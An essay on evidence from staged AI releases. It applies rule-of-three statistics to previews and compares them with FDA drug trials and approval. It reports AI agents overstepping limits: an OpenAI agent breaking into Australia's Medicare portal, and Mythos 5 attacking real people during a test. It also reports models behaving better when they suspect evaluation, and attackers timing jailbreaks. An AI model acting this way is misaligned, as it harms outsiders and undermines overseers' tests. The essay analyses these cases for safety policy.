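Suppose each use of a model independently has the same probability p of causing a harmful event. The chance of seeing no events in n uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing an event. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30.

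| Uses without a harmful event | Upper bound on the rate | Events in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

A thousand uses are enough to find a common fault. If a fault occurs in one use in 100, the developer should see about ten cases and will almost certainly see at least one. But a disaster that happens once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in 1,000 uses, and about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000.

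The same arithmetic applies to tests. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is useful evidence about behaviour common enough to appear in the simulation, but behaviour that never appeared could still happen as often as about once in 18,000 tasks.

The size of the next step also matters. If no events occur in one stage and the next has k times as many uses, that result is still consistent with up to about 3k events in the next stage. For a tenfold step, that is about 30 events, however large the first stage was. For a step from 100,000 uses to a billion, it is about 30,000.

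The rule of three uses only the count, but a developer usually has other reasons for thinking a model safe or dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, considers how to include such prior beliefs in the estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model causes a certain harm once in 1,000 uses, and a 50% chance that it never does. After 1,000 uses without that harm, the probability that the model causes it falls to about 27%. If the suspected rate is one in a million instead, the same 1,000 uses lower the probability only from 50% to 49.98%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the preview.

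Uses in a preview also aren't independent. The 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview could have sent millions of requests between them, but the sample for estimating what share of companies would misuse the model is only 20. Even if none of the 20 misused it, the true share could still be 14%.

### Early users are a poor sample of later ones

Those 20 companies weren't a random sample either, because developers choose early users they expect to behave well. Better vetting makes the stage safer, but it also means developers learn less about misuse.

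In the earlier example, a group of 1,000 vetted users had a 0.1% chance of including an attacker. Even if every attacker in the group would succeed, the developer would see no attacks 99.9% of the time. Adding more users of the same kind would help very little.

Honest users also differ from one another. A security team checks an agent's work and can often tell when something has gone wrong, but someone using the same agent to tidy up their files may not notice that it deleted the wrong ones. Giving access only to security teams is also unlikely to show how often a biology classifier will block questions about symptoms. A developer could learn more about such problems by giving a random sample of ordinary customers early access to the new model with its most dangerous abilities switched off, though it would still need to hire attackers to learn about attacks.

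### Harm that surfaces late

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal.

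After reviewing billions of agent training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The team emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

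Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had read both public and non-public files. The prime minister said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The breach happened while OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, rather than in a customer preview. But OpenAI could see everything its own agent did and still took nearly eight weeks to record the breach, so it might take at least as long to discover harm done by a customer's agent. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light faster, but iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI didn't notice for a week.

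Suppose that harms take 60 days on average to surface, with some appearing much sooner and others much later. If use is spread evenly over a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's, only about 10% of the harms it causes will have surfaced by the last day. A developer that has seen no harms should then raise the rule-of-three bound tenfold, from 3/n to 30/n. If it waits another 60 days before widening access, about two-thirds of those harms will have surfaced, and the bound falls to about 4.5/n. Early users can keep working in the meantime, so waiting delays only people who don't yet have access.

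Waiting helps only if the evidence still exists at review. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, most records would be gone by a review on day 54. Anthropic also lets some security customers use Mythos 5.2 with no retention until it finishes a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own computers. A developer that plans to wait 60 days for evidence of harm should keep at least the suspicious records that long, and agree with customers beforehand on how.

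### Attackers can wait

A criminal who finds a jailbreak during a preview has good reasons not to use it yet. The preview has few accounts to hide among, the developer is watching closely, and one careless attack could lead the developer to fix the flaw. If the developer has promised general availability within weeks, the criminal loses little by waiting. Attacks would then be less frequent during the preview than afterwards, and neither a larger sample nor a longer preview would correct for the difference.

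This is an argument from incentives, and direct evidence that attackers wait for a wider release would be hard to collect. There is better evidence that spending more time helps attackers get past safeguards. The UK government reported that its AI Security Institute had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. More recent safeguards have resisted attack for much longer, as the tests of Fable 5 showed. But an attacker who can spend months looking for a jailbreak can also choose when to use it.

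Attackers may hold back a jailbreak until access widens, but paid testers earn money or reputation by reporting one promptly. Their results are therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than a lack of attacks during a preview. The developer also has to be ready to narrow access again just after widening it, when attackers who waited are most likely to act.

### Models that suspect a test

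A developer also needs to know whether the model will behave the same way in the next stage. Anthropic found that suspicion of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices more often than those of other recent Claude models. The finding is based partly on tools that read a model's internal activity, so it includes suspicions the model never expressed. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimated how much those suspicions change the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

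One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a developer that saw only the 7% rate would be much too confident that the model avoids such shortcuts.

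A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Since suspicion can make a model behave better or worse in tests, a developer can't just add a safety margin to its test scores. Anthropic, reviewing incidents of this kind, also describes how hard it is to build tests that predict real-world behaviour.

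Real customers' work should look less like a test to a model, which is one of the best arguments for limited stages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests remain necessary but that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That is persuasive if the early users are doing ordinary work, but less so if they spend the preview probing the model for weaknesses, because this recreates the conditions of a test.

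### What early use does teach

Limited stages are good at measuring things that happen often. If classifiers block 5% of sessions, a sample of 10,000 will measure that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 1.4. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's ordinary products, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but only attack tests can confirm that.

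To find the rate of false alarms, somebody must also read a sample of the blocked requests and decide which were harmless. A few hundred are enough for a good estimate. The developer can then adjust the classifier and measure again within days.

Even in a small release stage, one working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, whereas a month without reports is only weak evidence that they are sound. Reports remain useful after the hole is fixed, because the developer can add each technique to a permanent set of tests. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so finding a hole in one model could help protect the next.

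Early users also run into ordinary failures, such as agents that misread instructions or stop halfway through a job. Developers will miss many of these if they rely on complaints. For Astra, OpenAI monitored all outside use in which the model operates tools for misaligned behaviour, even though this took significant computing power. Such monitoring makes a small stage more informative, because the upper limit a developer can put on how often a harm occurs depends on how many cases it would have noticed.

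### What Project Glasswing repaired

Early use also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's published figures on Project Glasswing show how much software defenders repaired in that time.

The results were best where the people who found the flaws also controlled the code. Anthropic reported on May 22, about six weeks after the launch, that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found when it used Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version.

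Few of the flaws disclosed in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, had been patched. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

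Some of the gap was due to timing. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers hadn't announced. But serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The gap remained three months later. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records when the project was nearly five months old. Findings had risen to 26,153. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, while its detailed ledger listed 202, so between 0.8% and 1.6% of the findings had a recorded fix. Fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, because people had to check each one first.

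The unrepaired findings are probably less dangerous than one would expect from their number. Of the findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier had already found the May figures odd and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for them. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but that doesn't explain why two of its own totals differ by a factor of two.

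According to the dashboard, maintainers were patching roughly 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need about a year and a half to clear the flaws already reported to them, far longer than the two months between Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5. A head start of a few weeks is therefore a big help to a company like Mozilla but much less help to a volunteer with a backlog of reports.

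### A promotion rule written in advance

A developer can use these limits to write a promotion rule, which states before a stage begins what would justify moving to the next one. For example, the developer of a hosted coding agent with 10,000 users might want to expand to 100,000, but worry that the agent will enter a computer system without permission. It might tolerate at most one such case in 100,000 tasks, and expect to see only half the cases in time because its monitors miss some and others surface too late.

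In an illustrative limited release to 10,000 users, a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a problem occurs in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If it could detect every case, the rule of three would require 300,000 tasks without one. Because it detects only half, it needs 600,000 tasks with no detected case, or 60 per user.

| Part of the rule | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
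| Measure | Confirmed cases of the agent entering a system without permission |
| Sample | 600,000 tasks, including ordinary customers' work |
| Waiting time | 60 days after the last task in the sample, keeping the records needed to investigate |
| Widen tenfold | No cases seen, and no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of outside testing |
| Hold | One case: extend the sample once, to 950,000 tasks. Two to six cases, a second case during the extension, or a universal jailbreak: repair the cause and start again |
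| Withdraw | Seven or more cases, or any single case that seriously harms an outsider |

One case doesn't prove that the true rate is above the limit, but it raises the upper bound on that rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs the larger sample. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, allowing this extension raises the chance of wrongly widening access from 5% to nearly 8%, and unlimited extensions would raise it further. Seven cases would be strong evidence that the rate is over the limit, since a model exactly at the limit would produce that many only about 3% of the time. If any case is serious, the developer should act on it the same day, regardless of the count.

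Each verdict is still one of a few fixed options, but the size of the next expansion can vary with the evidence. After a clean result, a developer that expanded to ten times as many users could still see up to 60 cases in the next six million tasks. If it could tolerate only 12, it should at most double the number of users. For a harm so severe that even one case would be unacceptable, no practical sample is large enough, and the developer has to rely on vetting, safeguards and tests of the ability itself.

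Rules like this would be slow. Each step would take three months, one of use and two of waiting, so going from 10,000 users to 100 million in four tenfold steps would take a year. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months of one another, and some of the evidence about one model stops applying when the next replaces it. Companies under that kind of competitive pressure are unlikely to accept such a schedule for everything a model can do. The schedule is more realistic for a few dangerous abilities behind a capability gate, where a year's delay affects far fewer people.

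## What drug approval shows about releasing in phases

Drug companies already work that slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, expects them to test a new drug on larger and larger groups of people over several years. Medicine therefore offers decades of evidence, including some well-documented mistakes, on how well access to a product can be matched to confidence in it.

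### From 20 volunteers to millions of patients

Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its animal results and trial plan. Officials have 30 days to review them and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, which also describes the three trial phases that usually follow the review.

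| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what else does it do? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it help a specific group, and what are the rarer side effects? | 25–30% |

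Multiplying the shares in the last column gives 6 or 7 successes for every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1. Even drugs that a company expects to sell well can fail late. Del-desiran, a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy, missed its goal in a late-stage trial in 2026 after Novartis' chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. By contrast, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon all went from a first group of outsiders to paying customers within two weeks. Three models are a small sample, and AI companies do much of their screening before the first stage. But a stage that no product ever fails may do little more than delay release.

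Exposure also grows within Phase 1, because researchers start with a low dose and raise it in steps. Many cancer trials use a rule called 3+3. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if all three are unharmed. Two or more cases end the increases. If each patient has a probability p of a serious side effect, the chance of moving to the next dose is

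(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

A dose passes 91% of the time when p is 10%, 49% when it is 30% and 17% when it is 50%. The rule is crude, since a dose that seriously harms half the patients still passes about one time in six. But researchers know before they start what result would stop them. AI companies published no comparable numbers for the staged releases of 2026 described earlier.

After Phase 3, the company applies to sell the drug for a particular use, and the FDA approves it or doesn't. If it does, the number of people taking the drug can jump from 3,000 to millions. When 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If half of the 3,000 took a placebo instead, it could be as high as 1 in 500. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring the drug after approval, and some companies run Phase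 4 trials with several thousand more patients.

Approval limits what the company may advertise more than what patients may take. Doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for diseases, at doses or to kinds of patient that the approval doesn't cover, which is known as off-label use. The decision to allow sales is thus a yes or no, and in one respect a yes is broader than the public launch of a gated AI model, because no official checks each prescription the way Anthropic's classifiers check each request to Fable 5.

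### Six volunteers in London

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers at a private trial unit in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and some cancers. British and German regulators had approved the trial, and the dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. All six volunteers soon developed organ failure and needed intensive care, though none died.

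A tiny dose and a small group didn't protect the volunteers, because staff gave the drug to one person after another without waiting to see how each one reacted. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the first volunteer was already showing ill effects when the sixth got the infusion. Monkeys had earlier released low levels of the same immune signals that overwhelmed the volunteers, and TeGenero's brochure for investigators mentioned the danger.

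The British government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff to recommend changes. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that, for trials of this kind, the group advised giving the first dose to one person and leaving enough time for any reaction to develop. Researchers call this sentinel dosing. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of harming each volunteer. If six people take it together, it harms three on average. If they take it one at a time and the researchers stop at the first injury, it harms about one. The dose and the planned number of volunteers stay the same, and the only drawback is that the trial takes longer.

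A developer could do something similar with a new AI agent by letting one customer run it with full permissions for a few days, then checking the logs before the next customer starts. Each step would be much shorter than the three-month stages in the promotion rule above, but it would catch only faults that appear quickly.

Spacing out doses in a drug trial helps only if somebody has the authority to stop the next dose and learns of problems in time. European regulators issued a guideline on first trials in people in 2007, but it didn't prevent another disaster in 2016. A volunteer in Rennes, France, went to hospital with neurological symptoms after several daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474, and died a week later. The other volunteers in the same group had received their next dose the morning after the first one fell ill. Regulators revised the guideline, and the new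 version took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

Some harms appear too late to be caught by any practical gap between dosing one patient and the next. Fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug tested in the early 1990s, had seemed safe in animals at doses a hundred times higher than people received. Researchers then gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first saw no liver damage. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala reports that seven patients still developed severe liver damage after they stopped taking it. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

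A trial of two to four weeks was too short to reveal this harm, however many patients it included, and withdrawing the drug didn't undo the damage. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers choose doses, attributes the harm to a transporter specific to humans that carried the drug into the part of the cell it damaged. Longer animal tests might still have given a warning, but nobody had run them before the trial. Attarwala reports that when researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, the animals showed the same kind of damage from the 12th week. The equivalent for an AI developer is a fault that appears only after months of use, when a short preview has ended.

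### Approval on provisional evidence

Patients with a fatal disease may not have time to wait for Phase 3. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company normally has to show that patients live longer, feel better or function better. Under accelerated approval it can rely on a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, that the FDA considers "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit". It can then sell the drug but must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

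This route is graded only in that the approval is provisional. Doctors can prescribe the drug as freely as one with full approval, so exposure is no smaller. Manski's formula would instead have limited how many patients got the drug until the evidence improved.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks every cancer use that the FDA granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, a total of 167 uses of 113 drugs.

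| Status in August 2024 | Approved uses | Median time from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.8 years |
| Unresolved | 34 (20%) | Not applicable |

Approving drugs early inevitably leads to some withdrawals, and a programme with none would probably be making patients wait too long. The reasons for the withdrawals are more troubling. In 12 of the 31 cases the drug showed no benefit, and another 10 raised concerns about safety or effectiveness. In the remaining nine, the company never produced the confirmatory data. The 61% figure also somewhat overstates the programme's success, since some confirmatory trials measured another surrogate instead of whether patients lived longer.

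The medians understate the delays because they leave out cases that are still unresolved. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had missed the deadline for their trials. It also covers 23 withdrawn approvals based on trials without a comparison group. Withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case. On that timetable, an AI company would be deciding whether to withdraw a model long after replacing it.

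Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. Among the withdrawn uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, those with a trial already under way at approval left the market after a median of 3.8 years, compared with 7.3 years for the rest. These groups are small, and companies that start trials promptly may differ in other ways. Still, the effect is plausible, because once a drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from a trial that might lead to its withdrawal. An AI developer could apply the same principle by hiring outside testers, setting up monitoring and agreeing on data retention before it opens a release stage.

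Tibau and colleagues also scored each drug's benefit on a scale that European cancer doctors use. The odds of withdrawal were about 4.6 times higher for drugs whose early trials had suggested only a low benefit. That estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. Still, the evidence available at approval helped indicate which drugs would be withdrawn, and a plain approval did not reflect it. Regulators could have set shorter deadlines for the weakest drugs, or restricted them to fewer patients, without refusing any of them.

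### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 12 years. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 for women who had already had a premature baby. In the trial that supported the approval, 37% of women taking the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those taking a placebo. Pregnancy length was a surrogate for the babies' health, so a second trial had to show that the babies were healthier.

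That trial, with about 1,700 women, reported its results in 2019. The drug hadn't made the babies healthier or lengthened pregnancies, and about 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October, and its staff proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, and at that hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023.

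Getting the evidence took eight years, and acting on it took another four. In December 2022 Congress tried to shorten both delays by giving the FDA a quicker way to withdraw drugs and letting it require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval. The quicker procedure would have helped with Makena, but requiring an early start wouldn't have, because the confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, before approval. Approval made the trial harder to complete. American women could now get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo, so the researchers recruited most participants abroad. AI developers face the same difficulty, since it is hard to learn how people fare without a model once everyone can use it.

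Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other still showed no benefit. When the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favourable trial was good enough to serve as the main evidence, ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm anyway, based on a surrogate measure, the drug's removal of deposits called amyloid plaques from the brain. It gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial.

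Aduhelm cost $56,000 a year at first, and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in clinical trials. Most people with Alzheimer's disease are old enough for Medicare, so the decision nearly eliminated the drug's market, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

Medicare in effect restored the restriction the FDA had declined to impose, by allowing access mainly where that access would produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers who refuse to recommend or cover a product as a second line of defence when the regulator isn't strict enough. AI has weaker equivalents. A bank can refuse to give a new agent access to its systems, and an insurer can exclude losses the agent causes from its policies, but criminals don't need anyone's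 approval to use a generally available model.

### Access before approval and restrictions after it

Under expanded access, a patient with a serious disease, no good alternative and no suitable trial to join can ask for an experimental drug before it has any approval. The FDA grants almost every request, but the company must also agree to supply the drug. Trusted access to AI is similar in that someone considers individual applicants. However, a cancer patient gets early access because waiting could be fatal, whereas a security team gets early access to a model because the developer trusts the team and expects it to protect others.

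The FDA can also keep restrictions on an approved drug through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest versions require doctors and pharmacies to register, or patients to have tests before each supply. Thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, is sold in the United States under such a programme, and women who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests to receive it. Checking each patient works better than a single verdict on the drug because the risk is acceptable for some patients and terrible for others, which is also the rationale for a capability gate.

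Clozapine shows how the conditions on a drug's release can change over time. It often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in fewer than 1% of patients it destroys so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection can kill. After several deaths in Finland in 1975, many countries restricted it or stopped its sale. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Under the eventual schedule, each patient had tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly after that. Pharmacies had to confirm the results before dispensing more.

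The schedule was well designed, because the danger is greatest in the first few months and the tests became less frequent as it fell. But many patients who might have benefited never got the drug, partly because the tests and paperwork put doctors off. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary, and in June 2025 the agency ended it. The FDA still recommends the blood tests but leaves doctors to arrange them.

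The restriction on clozapine had lasted nearly 36 years in one form or another. Officials had clear records of patients with dangerous blood counts, but patients who went without the drug were much harder to count. AI developers likewise struggle to count researchers who abandon work after a classifier blocks it. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology gate after two months, but nothing obliges a developer to review its restrictions. A fixed date for deciding whether to keep each one would help.

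### Europe's attempt at gradual licensing

Since 2006 the European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation, its nearest equivalent of accelerated approval, which expires after one year unless it is renewed. The company has to meet specific obligations, such as finishing a trial, and regulators reconsider the balance of benefits and risks at each renewal. By mid-2016, 11 of the first 30 medicines authorised this way had full authorisation, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

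Withdrawing a drug can take years even when its authorisation has an expiry date. The date should make withdrawal easier, because a regulator that loses confidence can decline to renew. Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease, received conditional authorisation in 2014. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised against renewing it in September 2023, after confirmatory trials had failed to show a clear benefit. The company asked for further reviews, families campaigned to keep the drug, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025. Officials must decide by the deadline, but the decision is still painful once patients depend on the drug. A company that withdrew a widely used AI model would face the same problem on a larger scale.

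The EMA tested a more ambitious idea, called adaptive pathways, from 2014 to 2016. A company would first get a drug authorised for a small group of patients with the greatest need, then widen the group as evidence accumulated from trials and records of ordinary use. This is the closest any large drug regulator has come to expanding the use of a drug in step with confidence in it. Companies submitted 62 proposals, and the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion.

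Critics led by the sociologist Courtney Davis argued in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2016 that the plan would lower the standard of evidence. They pointed out that companies often finish promised studies late or not at all, and that records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for randomised trials because patients who get a drug differ from those who don't. Regulators also find it hard to remove a drug already on sale. Germany's institute for assessing medicines raised similar doubts about the quality of the evidence.

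The record of accelerated approval largely supports these critics. The first stage also might not stay small, because a regulator can authorise a drug for a small group but can't easily stop doctors from prescribing it to others. The EMA ended the pilot by adding the idea to its existing advice to companies, without creating a new kind of licence. Developers of hosted AI models can more easily keep a stage to its intended size, because they can enforce the limit through their own systems.

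### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently been trying to make decisions faster. In 2025 it began offering vouchers for drugs it considered national priorities, which would shorten their review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would become the default for approval, though the agency still asks for two main trials in its guide to clinical research.

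By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials. The FDA's leaders argued that modern trials come with much better biological evidence, which makes a fluke easier to recognise. They may be right about many drugs, but Aduhelm shows that biological evidence can also mislead.

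The FDA is considering a similar trade for medical products that use generative AI. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on how to assess these products before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). Among other things, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before marketing in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to DHInsights (2026).

Weaker tests before approval are reasonable only if somebody will notice what the tests missed, and the FDA isn't in a strong position to do that. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Congress's auditors, which found that the FDA considered its monitoring of products on the market "inadequate". Harmful events went unreported or reached officials late.

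But strict tests also have drawbacks. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and only 8% in the United States. One company's chest X-ray software can report 124 kinds of finding abroad, but the FDA has authorised five. The gap is large enough that American patients are probably missing some useful tools. We can't tell how many from these figures, because a device's presence on the European market is weak evidence that it works.

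It is also unclear how long the FDA's new approach will last. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had put the pace of the agency's AI strategy in doubt (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An approved drug contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial, and the company needs permission for important changes to how it makes the drug. But a hosted AI model can behave differently after a change to its instructions, its classifiers or the tools it can use. Anthropic also replaced Fable 5 twice within about five months. The FDA has faced this problem with medical software, and it lets companies get planned changes approved in advance. But in its August paper, the FDA asks what to do when nobody can specify all the future changes to a generative AI tool, which is the normal situation for a general-purpose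 model.

Drug trials also have few participants who want to cause harm. Phase 3 patients don't perfectly represent later patients, since researchers often exclude people who are very old or have other diseases, but a disease doesn't change to get past a trial the way attackers adapt to get past the limited release of an AI model. Attackers may also wait for a wider release. Opioids are the main exception among drugs, because people divert and resell them, and the FDA's process handled them badly. Trials established how well the pills relieved pain, but regulators could learn little from them about what would happen once millions of pills were in circulation.

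Most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it, and a trial has to get their informed consent. When somebody uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients there never agreed to the risk. A developer therefore can't justify a risky first stage by saying its early users accepted the risk. A small first stage also limits harm less reliably than a small drug trial does.

The last difference is who decides. A drug company needs permission from an agency that didn't develop the drug, doesn't profit from it and can see the underlying data. In AI, the company that built the model usually makes the formal decision, even when officials press it to wait. Governments could change this because it depends on institutions, not technology, and several people have proposed that they do.

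### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee in 2023 an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, revived the idea in May 2026, saying that models which might create security weaknesses should be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A month later the president's order on frontier AI ruled out mandatory licensing.

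Supporters of FDA-style approval for AI disagree about where to require it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring it for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, because a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. Developers would have to prove their models safe, outside auditors would check the evidence, and high-risk uses would need a second approval. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but it thinks the FDA's methods fit finished applications much better. A regulator can test whether a product reads X-rays safely, but it can't list every harm a general-purpose model might do.

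Both institutes have a point, and the choice depends on the harm. Testing each application would work for a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who uses the underlying model directly and has no product to submit for approval. Controls against that danger have to apply to the model itself or be part of the developer's account checks.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a narrower proposal: mandatory review before release for cybersecurity alone. It concedes that the FDA is an imperfect model for AI, since a drug has a known formula while an AI model's behaviour depends on how people use it and what it is connected to. It argues that hacking ability is easier to test because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. That is true of a single flaw but less true of a model as a whole, because somebody still has to decide how many broken systems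 are enough, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator would have to make the same judgement, but it would not be selling the model.

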